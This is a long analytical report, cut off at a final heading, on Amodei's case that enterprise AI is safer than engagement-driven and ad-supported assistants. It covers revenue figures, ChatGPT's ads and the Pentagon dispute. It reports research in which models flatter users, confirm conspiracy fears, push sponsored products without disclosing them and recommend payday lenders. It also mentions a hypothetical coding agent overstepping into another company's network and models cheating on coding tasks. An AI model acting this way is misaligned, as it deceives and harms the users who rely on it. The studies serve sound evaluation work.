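# Dario Amodei's case for enterprise AI over engagement-driven and ad-supported AI

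## How Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI assistant Claude. He and six colleagues left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2021 to start Anthropic in the belief that safety would be a competitive advantage as well as an ethical duty, according to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and programmers. Amodei argues that selling to these customers conflicts less with safety than offering a consumer product that depends on attention or advertising. In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to keep advertising out of Claude. Five days later, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

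The argument combines three claims: that advertising distorts an assistant, that selling to businesses does not, and that Anthropic's choice makes AI safer overall. A reader could accept the first and reject the other two. All three depend on who pays for an assistant and what they are paying for.

### Who pays

Under metered usage, a company bills for the text a model reads and writes, counted in tokens, which are short pieces of words. The customer is usually a software developer or a firm that connects its own programs to the model through an API (application programming interface). According to the research firm Sacra, developers can buy access to Claude this way from Anthropic or through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock.

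A subscriber pays a flat fee instead. Claude Pro costs an individual $20 a month, and employers buy subscriptions for their staff. The fee doesn't rise with use, but the vendor's computing costs do, so vendors cap how much a subscriber can use. These caps make subscriptions partly metered. In November 2026 OpenAI corrected a billing mistake and told subscribers they would hit their limits on its newest model 40% faster, according to a TechCrunch story that Ammon News republished as *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Subscribers who wanted to keep up their old pace would have to buy credits or a bigger plan.

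With advertising, the customer is the advertiser, who pays to reach users. The users themselves pay little or nothing. In this report, "ad-supported AI" means any assistant that advertisers fund at least in part, whether the ads appear beside the answers or shape them.

Enterprise customers are companies, public bodies and other organisations that pay to use AI in their own work or to build products on it. The term covers them whether they buy metered usage, subscriptions or both. Some of their products are consumer apps, so the people talking to the model may be consumers even when the revenue is counted as enterprise.

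Engagement is how long people use a product and how often they return. Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product to raise those measures, whether or not the user benefits. An advertising business has a reason to want engagement, since each extra conversation is another place to put an ad. A company that sells flat-rate subscriptions has mixed incentives, because customers who never use the app will cancel, but heavy use raises the company's costs without raising its revenue.

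Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. It can arise even in products without advertising. Developers commonly use preference training, which teaches a model to give the answers that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate more highly. Because people sometimes rate flattery highly, this training can encourage sycophancy.

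### Anthropic's revenue and customers

The best figures on Anthropic come from the S-1 it filed on 26 October 2026, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), an article on the advertising trade site PPC Land, reports that Anthropic began selling commercially in 2023 and took in $41 million that year. Sales grew to $386 million the next year and reached $4.585 billion in 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion. Of that, $11.555 billion came in the second quarter, up from $787 million in the same quarter of 2025.

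All this revenue came from metered usage and subscriptions, with none from advertising. In early 2025 Anthropic spent about $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar it took in, but by the second quarter of 2026 it spent only 48 cents. It made an operating profit of $974 million in that quarter, the only profitable one among the results it disclosed, though it still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

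About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from organisations, Amodei said in a CNBC interview at the World Economic Forum, released on 22 January as Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026). By June the share was above 80%, and more than 1,000 corporate clients were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. The S-1 lists more than 11,900 customers that each generated at least $100,000 in the twelve months to 30 September 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026), but that total includes some heavy individual users as well as organisations.

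MediaPost also put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in June. A run rate scales up a recent stretch of revenue to twelve months, so it can mislead when that stretch was unusually strong or weak, as EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) explains. Four times Anthropic's second-quarter revenue is $46.2 billion, which roughly supports the $47 billion figure.

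Pay-per-token sales with no minimum commitment are Anthropic's largest sales channel, according to the investment firm InterCapital, ahead of reserved-capacity contracts with large companies and of consumer plans. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thought the revenue looked repeatable "but not necessarily contractual", and expected usage-based billing to replace subscriptions altogether. Without a commitment, customers can also reduce their spending by using fewer tokens. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America as entering a phase of sticker shock over AI just as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC at the time that worry about cost was the fairest criticism of AI so far.

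Coding tools clearly account for a good part of Anthropic's revenue, but nobody outside the company seems to know how much. The main one is Claude Code, which takes a task from a programmer, such as fixing a bug, then reads and edits the project's files, runs tests and returns the changes for review. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* reports that Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, about 18% of a total run rate of $14 billion, but it also cites reports from the spring that put the share between 50% and 60%. Both figures can be right only if the share tripled in a few months or the later reports counted other products too, so neither deserves much weight.

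Anthropic is also tied to advertising indirectly, through Google and Amazon. They are its two largest suppliers of computing, and they own two of the world's biggest advertising businesses. Rijo points out that both companies hold stakes in Anthropic and resell its models.

### Claude as a consumer product

Anthropic also earns substantial revenue from customers other than enterprises. If enterprises still accounted for 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, other customers paid it about $3.3 billion in those six months, or a little less if the enterprise share had risen slightly.

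Claude also topped the US iPhone download chart in early March 2026. The chart ranks new installations over a short period, so it does not show how many people kept using Claude. The revenue is better evidence that Anthropic runs a real consumer business.

### OpenAI's mixture

OpenAI earns money in all three ways. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion in October 2026, some $20 billion below figures reported earlier (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Axios). That figure had barely changed by the end of November.

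OpenAI and Anthropic both now get most of their revenue from organisations, but OpenAI also sells ads. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that enterprise customers made up 40% of the business and could reach half by the end of the year, according to *Davos turns into the enterprise AI sales showcase*, from the research firm EMARKETER. By Sacra's figures, the enterprise share had passed half by August.

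### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI set out its plan for ads on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), by its executive Fidji Simo. OpenAI would show ads to adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans would stay ad-free, as would the Business and Enterprise plans, so OpenAI too keeps ads away from its enterprise customers.

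The ads would appear at the bottom of an answer, labelled and visibly separated from the text above. Simo's post included the principles that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, both of which bear directly on the dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI also promised never to sell users' data to advertisers and always to offer a way to avoid ads.

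OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system chose ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. Somebody looking up recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers received totals, such as views and clicks, but no conversations or personal details. OpenAI kept ads out of accounts it believed belonged to under-18s and away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Free users could switch ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

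OpenAI has promised that ads will not affect ChatGPT's answers, but it does use what people write to choose the ads, and its systems for doing so have become increasingly elaborate. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that by October a custom language model was interpreting what a user wanted across several turns of conversation, running auctions among advertisers and placing the winning ads.

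The way advertisers pay has changed too. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertisers in most campaigns now either pay per click or let the system aim their bids at a result such as a purchase. Many also use tools that track what people do after leaving ChatGPT. Under these terms, OpenAI earns little from an hour of idle chat but can earn much more from a conversation in which someone is about to buy something. The company tells marketers that people work out what to buy while using ChatGPT.

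The boundary between ad and answer may also get harder to see. In January Simo wrote that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly before deciding whether to buy, and in August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to deal with consumers inside ChatGPT. An advertiser's chat window inside a chat product will need more careful labelling than an ad under a recipe, which is easy to recognise.

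### How far the ads have spread

The programme reached $100 million in annualised revenue in under two months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In late March OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them, though it gave no figures for either. It also announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May it opened a self-service tool that let US businesses buy ads without going through an agency, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported. The United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea had followed by August.

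On 31 August OpenAI announced that its advertising business had a run rate of $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers, and was available in more than 40 countries. Self-service ad sales were about to open in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. ChatGPT then had over a billion weekly users. OpenAI has also courted advertisers with new tools, hires from Meta and lower prices, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*.

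Friar said on 3 December that OpenAI's ads had reached a $3 billion annual run rate on Cyber Monday, less than a month after hitting $2 billion. The $3 billion figure is one day's ad revenue, about $8 million, multiplied by 365, and Cyber Monday was the busiest day of the year for online shopping. Friar warned against overselling it. The $2 billion rate is the safer figure and equals about 4% of OpenAI's revenue.

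OpenAI had told investors to expect much more from ads, with projections of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2030, Axios reported in April. If the 2026 figure meant money earned within the calendar year, OpenAI will almost certainly miss it. The run rate did not reach $1 billion until the end of August, so ads cannot have earned much more than half a billion dollars by then, and even a steady annual pace of $3 billion from September to December would add only another billion. Anthropic's non-enterprise customers probably paid it more in six months than ChatGPT's ads will earn in all of 2026.

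The 2030 figure assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 of advertising per user per year. At the November pace, OpenAI was earning around $2 per user per year. More users alone will not close that gap, so OpenAI would have to show more ads, charge more for each or get more people to act on them. It is under some pressure to raise this revenue soon. On 6 December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the company wants its staff to prioritize short-term revenue over adding users.

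## Amodei's argument that enterprise sales fit safety better

Amodei gave his fullest account of why Anthropic sells mainly to organisations in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Bloomberg Originals, 2026). Bloomberg released it on 17 June, but Chang filmed it on 30 April, according to a photo caption in Egypt Independent, so his remarks predate a difficult summer for the company. Chang asked whether the bet on coding and enterprise was a values decision or a business decision.

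Amodei began by arguing that frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, cost so much that building them takes a company, which needs a business model. If the business model conflicts with the company's values, he argued, the company ends up either betraying its values or becoming irrelevant. As an example, he said that social media and AI video products encourage engagement and even addiction because advertising revenue depends on the minutes people spend paying attention.

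Amodei argues that enterprises want useful models, and that they care about trust because they expect to work with a supplier for years. He also says most of the good he hopes AI will do would come through organisations, such as the drug companies and academic groups that look for cures. He concludes that Anthropic still faces conflicts and hard choices, but that their number is "much lower than it would be otherwise".

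### Earlier versions

A year earlier, Amodei's case for enterprise sales was mainly about capability and market size, and had little to do with safety. In July 2025 he told Alex Kantrowitz of the Big Technology Podcast that business customers gave Anthropic "better incentives to make the models better", according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He said that if a model improved from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry, perhaps 1% of consumers would care, while the drug company Pfizer might pay ten times more. He also expected business use of AI to outgrow consumer use.

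At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 3 December 2025, Amodei said of Anthropic that "we don't have to do any code reds". Altman had declared a "code red" at OpenAI that week to improve ChatGPT. Amodei meant that a company selling to businesses could avoid competing for consumers. At Davos the following January, he drew a similar contrast with companies that have to make money from huge numbers of free users.

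### The need for revenue

A company that has decided to build frontier models clearly needs revenue. Amodei explained the economics to Kantrowitz with invented numbers. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023. The model earns $200 million in 2024, but the company spends $1 billion that year on the next one and loses $800 million. In 2025 the newer model earns $2 billion while its successor costs $10 billion. Every model makes money, yet the company's losses grow each year until spending levels off or the models stop improving.

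Anthropic's real commitments are even larger. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in cash. Customers or new investors will have to supply the rest.

Amodei argues that Anthropic should build frontier models because other companies would build them anyway, and because a leading company can pull the industry towards better standards. This approach takes far more money than only studying other companies' models would. It makes commercial success part of his safety plan, so any business model he accepts must keep Anthropic near the front.

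The choice Amodei poses between betrayal and irrelevance is probably too stark. In another transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he conceded that "there are ways out, there are ways to dodge". His underlying worry is sound, but it also applies to enterprise sales. A company that must earn several times more each year to pay for its next model has a reason to hurry, whoever its customers are. Amodei admitted in February that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

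### Consumers without advertisers

Amodei moves quickly from "the consumer world" to advertising, but subscriptions can also fund consumer products. Anthropic's consumer business relies on subscriptions, and their flat fees give it no reason to want customers to spend more hours using the product. His argument therefore applies more to advertising than to selling to consumers.

Even advertising revenue depends only partly on how long people use a product. Because of how ChatGPT's advertisers now pay, OpenAI gains more from a sale than from a long chat, which is arguably a worse temptation in a product people ask for advice.

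Anthropic may also have chosen enterprise sales because it struggled to compete for consumers. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott told MediaPost that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". OpenAI had a huge lead with the public, which gave a smaller company good commercial reasons to look for customers elsewhere. Amodei, however, told Chang that Anthropic's consumer business was growing fast without much effort. Neither remark establishes Amodei's motives, but enterprise sales would create the same incentives whatever they were.

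### What business customers reward

Amodei's case is strongest on what business customers want and can test. A business that relies on Claude has good reasons to want careful handling of its data and accurate work, since praise for a faulty program doesn't make it run. It also has staff who can test a model before buying it, which most consumers lack.

The claim about long-term trust is weaker. When Chang pointed out that a developer could switch to a rival in an afternoon, Amodei replied that model quality mattered most and that Anthropic had never relied on customers staying put. That reply looked apt within months, when Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models worked less well in practice and partly to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions problems with data retention in Anthropic's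 Fable model. Business customers do seem to punish a supplier for falling behind, so selling to them gives less protection from code reds than Amodei suggested in December.

Trust also protects only the people whose interests the customer shares. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and he told Chang he was still about as worried. He said customers can use AI to cut costs, which often means hiring fewer people, or to do more with the staff they have. Anthropic encourages the second when it can, but it gets paid either way, and the workers who lose out aren't party to the contract.

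Amodei's claim that most benefits arrive through organisations has a similar gap. He counts universities, schools and nonprofits as enterprises, and with a definition that broad the claim is almost certainly true, but most large harms would arrive through organisations too. Readers also learn little from it about what Anthropic's customers are buying, a good part of which is help with writing software.

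### Paying by the token

Charging by usage gives an AI vendor less reason to make its models brief. Anthropic earns more if Claude takes more steps or writes longer answers, whether or not the extra text helps. An analyst told Morningstar that customers were using more tokens per task and that the added cost "flows into Anthropic". Some of that growth comes from agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) doing harder and more valuable work.

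Customers can push back because they see the bill and can compare it with the work done. An advertising business makes money from its users' attention and never bills them, so they have no such complaint to make. This check is weaker when an enterprise customer runs a consumer app. If a company builds an AI companion on Claude and designs it to keep lonely people talking, Anthropic earns more for every extra hour they talk. Although this counts as an enterprise sale, it creates much the same incentive that Amodei objects to.

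Flat fees, by contrast, give a company a reason to limit usage. Kantrowitz told Amodei about a developer who got $6,000 worth of metered usage a month from a $200 plan. Amodei said Anthropic hadn't fully understood how much people could get out of these plans and had recently adjusted the limits.

The same plans are now the subject of a proposed class action, *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026). Anthropic advertised its $100 and $200 Claude Max plans as giving five and 20 times more usage than Claude Pro. The plaintiffs, Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith, argue that buyers get much less. The multiples apply to each five-hour session, while the weekly limits rise by less. For one Claude model, the plaintiffs calculated that the plans gave 3.5 and six times Pro's weekly usage, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026).

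On 6 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let claims of negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract go ahead. He noted that Anthropic's explanation of the session limits was two links away from its main sales pages. He dismissed claims under two California laws on unfair business practices and false advertising, and rejected the argument that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. The court has not decided whether Anthropic misled anyone, but the case illustrates that a company's interests can conflict with its users' even if it sells no ads.

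### The Pentagon as a customer

The sharpest conflict between Anthropic and an enterprise customer involved the US military. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in 2025, as did OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Bloomberg's companion documentary, *Inside Anthropic* (2026). The terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted those limits relaxed, and Anthropic refused.

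On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The contract was worth less than 2% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of the year, but the ban on contractors threatened much more. No ChatGPT user could put that kind of pressure on OpenAI. Enterprise customers can be large and powerful, and a government can also make rules for its supplier.

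Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief. It won in California, where Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which didn't fit a real fear of sabotage.

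On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Anthropic's designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The government treated a limit that Anthropic regards as a safety feature as evidence of a security risk.

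Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Unless the court overturns the ruling, the military and its contractors remain barred from using Claude.

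The dispute supports Amodei's case in one way, since Anthropic kept to its limits at considerable risk. But Anthropic faced that hard choice because of an enterprise sale, which weakens his broader claim that such sales produce fewer hard choices.

The limits still permit a wide range of uses. In the documentary, Chang said Bloomberg had reported that the US military used Claude for AI-assisted targeting in the war in Iran. She asked about a US missile that reportedly hit a girls' school there and killed more than 150 people. Amodei said Anthropic didn't know exactly how the military had used its models and that a human had made the final decision. He also said this kind of targeting didn't violate Anthropic's red lines. The people most at risk from a targeting mistake have no say in whether Anthropic sells to the military.

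### Coding and the capability race

Amodei's Pfizer example complicates his safety argument. If business customers pay much more for a smarter model, they reward the company that makes models smarter fastest. Anyone who thinks rapid progress is the main danger might prefer a lab whose customers wouldn't notice if its model improved from undergraduate to graduate-level biochemistry.

Coding makes this incentive stronger. Amodei told Kantrowitz that a model that is better at coding helps develop the next model. Sales of coding tools also pay for computing power. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in the documentary that Claude was writing almost all of his team's code.

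Mowshowitz goes further in his reading of the S-1, describing Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow the development of frontier models only if the whole industry does.

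Enterprise customers do nothing to slow the AI race, but they can't be its only cause, since advertising revenue hasn't made OpenAI noticeably more patient. Amodei puts the chance of civilisational collapse at 10% to 25% and argues that Anthropic's actions lower that risk more than they raise it. Whether he is right depends on how much good Anthropic does by leading the race, and very little on its lack of advertising.

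### Revenue Anthropic gave up

Amodei can point to sales that Anthropic turned down. In September 2025 it barred companies whose majority owners are in restricted regions such as China, wherever the companies themselves are based, according to Senate testimony by its executive Tarun Chhabra (2025). Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, The Free Press Journal reported. If his figure is right, this was a serious sacrifice, since Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.6 billion.

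The other example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. It found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser alone. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. In the documentary, Amodei said that withholding the model had hurt the company "enormously commercially", but he gave no figure. He also said that Mythos had greatly accelerated research inside Anthropic, so the company still benefited greatly from it.

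The government later made some of the decision for Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, the White House acted in June, reportedly because of a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and worries about Chinese access and cybersecurity. New export controls required Anthropic to limit Mythos and Fable to US citizens, and in response it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Sales lost under that order are weak evidence of Anthropic's restraint.

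These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put its values ahead of revenue, but not that the enterprise model keeps the two aligned, since in both cases businesses wanted to buy and Anthropic had to refuse them. In the documentary, the company also explains its caution over Mythos by saying that a commercial leader has more room to be careful and that such restraint is very hard for anyone else. If so, Anthropic's caution depends on staying ahead, and having enterprise customers doesn't guarantee that it will.

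### Whether the customer mix predicts behaviour

Any safety benefit from enterprise sales might be visible in how models behave, but that behaviour also depends on how the developer trains them and which limits it insists on. Claude refused tasks that the Pentagon, a paying customer, wanted done, so Anthropic's policy outweighed the customer's wishes.

Keeping ads out also doesn't prevent some dangers. For example, a coding agent whose instructions wrongly describe a live network as a simulation could break into another company's system to finish its task. Enterprise work might even make this more likely, because customers who pay for finished tasks give developers a reason to train models that keep going.

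A single test of an Anthropic model against an OpenAI model couldn't settle whether enterprise sales fit safety better. OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from organisations too, and it competes with Anthropic for the same programmers, so the two companies' incentives overlap. They also train their models differently, and either could move ahead with its next release.

A test of Amodei's argument should measure flattery and a tendency to prolong conversations, which are the faults to expect from a business built on attention. A count of how often models cheat on programming tasks would interest business customers, but it wouldn't measure either fault. A better test would follow several companies for years and check their models for both faults each time the companies' sources of revenue changed.

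## Whether attention and advertising change what a model says

A company can distort an assistant's answers by training it to keep people talking, by training it to win their approval, or by taking money from advertisers who want a particular answer. These causes can occur together or separately, though arguments about ads in AI tend to treat them as one problem. A ban on advertising directly addresses only the last.

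### Amodei on flattery and addiction

In his Bloomberg interview, Amodei blamed advertising for products that encourage addiction. He had described the causes differently a few months earlier in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he listed sycophancy alongside deception, laziness and blackmail as evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control. On this account, flattery is a training failure that could happen to any developer, regardless of what it sells.

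Later in the essay he considers how AI could make human life worse even if nobody used it to attack or oppress people. He thinks much could go wrong through "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions", which cover much more than advertising. He asks whether most people could end up "addicted" to AI, or "puppeted" by a system that tells them what to do and say all day. His proposed remedy is to improve Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave.

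Amodei also lists AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power, though he ranks them below several kinds of government. He writes that some companies have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users and could "brainwash" them. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to use their products as propaganda. In its no-ads pledge, Anthropic makes the narrower claim that ads inside an assistant would push its developer to chase engagement.

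### How preference training can reward flattery

Developers start with a language model trained on a huge collection of writing to predict text. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual next steps. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices. The preference model then scores the assistant's new answers, and further training adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher.

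A common formula links the scores to people's choices. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). If people choose a flattering answer over an equally useful plain one 60% of the time, the formula puts the flattering answer about 0.4 points ahead. Training pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answers, so unless the developer limits this, a mild preference among raters can lead the model to flatter habitually, in more than 60% of its answers.

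Training on human feedback can produce flattery even when nobody wants it and no advertiser takes part. Anthropic researchers linked human feedback to sycophancy in 2023. Developers now also train models on examples generated from written rules such as Claude's constitution, but Sharma and colleagues say human feedback still plays a central role.

### A worked example

Suppose someone tells an assistant that they can't fall asleep. The assistant might spend two minutes advising them to give up afternoon coffee, which works. It might instead spend twelve minutes discussing stress and bedroom lighting with them, without solving the problem. Or it might tell them that restless nights are a mark of a creative mind. The numbers below are invented.

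| Answer | Minutes spent | User's rating out of 10 | Extra sleep a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up afternoon coffee | 2 | 7 | 1 hour a night |
| Long conversation | 12 | 6 | None |
| Flattery | 3 | 9 | None |

Training for time spent rewards the long conversation, and training on ratings rewards the flattery. The coffee advice would be rewarded only if the company measured the extra sleep, which it will probably never hear about. Minutes and ratings are available immediately, which makes them tempting to train on.

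If a mattress company paid for each click, the most profitable answer would be whichever one sold the mattress. That answer might take two minutes and please the user. Charging for subscriptions removes this incentive, but the company still has a reason to flatter users, because pleased customers renew.

### Flattery without advertisers

ChatGPT had no ads until February 2026, but in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

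Experiments also suggest that people like the flattery that misleads them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had some people discuss a conflict with a sycophantic model and others with a less flattering one. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Its answers were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be why people felt less need to make up.

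Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for similar harm in 1.5 million conversations held on Claude's consumer app between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and rate how far each could lead the user to false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't their own, or actions at odds with their values. More than 95% of the ratings in a test set came within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

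A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, usually because Claude agreed with something the user already believed. It told some people who thought a conspiracy was stalking them that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. This is some of the best evidence for Amodei's view, since programming is a large part of what businesses buy from Anthropic. But all these conversations came from the same consumer app, so the difference reflects the topic and not the type of product. An AI companion built by an enterprise customer would fall into the riskiest category.

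Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, and a risky conversation doesn't always do harm. Still, a developer might train on these ratings, and they came from a product without ads. The researchers also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the riskier answer.

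People can even rate a model more highly when it argues for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy found the model more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. The model was far less effective at promoting conspiracies when instructed to use only accurate information. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them, evidently because OpenAI, which now sells ads, had trained it to resist.

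The evidence on training models to increase time spent is weaker. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return rather than counting their visits, and they didn't train a model to prolong conversations. Their result still suggests that a company trying to increase return visits could unintentionally make its model more flattering.

### Models told to favour sponsors

Advertisers' money can affect answers more directly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 models as assistants for a flight-booking company that earned commission from certain airlines. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The instructions encouraged favouring the sponsor but left the decision to the model. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

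The researchers also tried other situations. In one, the customer had already asked for a flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. In another, a student wanted help with a maths problem, and the sponsor was a study service. In a third, someone in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans.

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
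|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 28% | 50% | 83% |
| Suggested a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | 98% | 89% | 35–38% |
| Promoted the study service | 25% | 0% | 47% |
| Recommended a payday lender | 0–1% | 71% | Over 60% |

The disclosure figures cover only cases in which a model mentioned a sponsored flight. Claude did best on the flight recommendations and the loans but worst on disclosure, almost never telling customers that an airline was paying. Wu and colleagues warn that failing to disclose this could break US rules against deceptive advertising. They found no false statements about the flights from any model, so checking only for factual accuracy would have missed the problem.

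Telling a model to put the customer first didn't always help. Even when the researchers told GPT-5.1 to consider only the customer's interests, the rate at which it recommended the sponsored flight was often above 90%.

None of this shows that the ads in ChatGPT change its answers. OpenAI promises to keep ads separate from answers, whereas Wu and colleagues put the sponsors into the model's instructions. Their setup more closely resembles that of a travel company that builds an assistant on another company's model. That company would be an enterprise customer, so selling to businesses doesn't by itself keep sponsors out of the answers.

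### Whether people follow sponsored advice

Wu and colleagues used simulated customers, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each picked a Kindle book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

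| How the sponsored books appeared | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Position made little difference, but persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the sponsored share. This supports OpenAI's decision to separate ads from answers and shows how important it is to maintain that separation. The small drop in the sponsored share with labels was not statistically significant, so labels may not be enough if the ads themselves begin to converse, as OpenAI has suggested they might.

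Only 22% of people who used the persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, and 15% did when it tried to hide the persuasion. The stakes were low, however, as most people took a dollar when the researchers offered it in place of the book. People might be more careful when choosing a flight or a loan.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a rerun of sponsored-recommendation experiments on twelve models. A request of about thirty tokens from the user removed the sponsor's advantage on every model, but the researchers found no such remedy for harmful products. Users who don't suspect a bias also have little reason to make the request.

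### Slow persuasion and open persuasion

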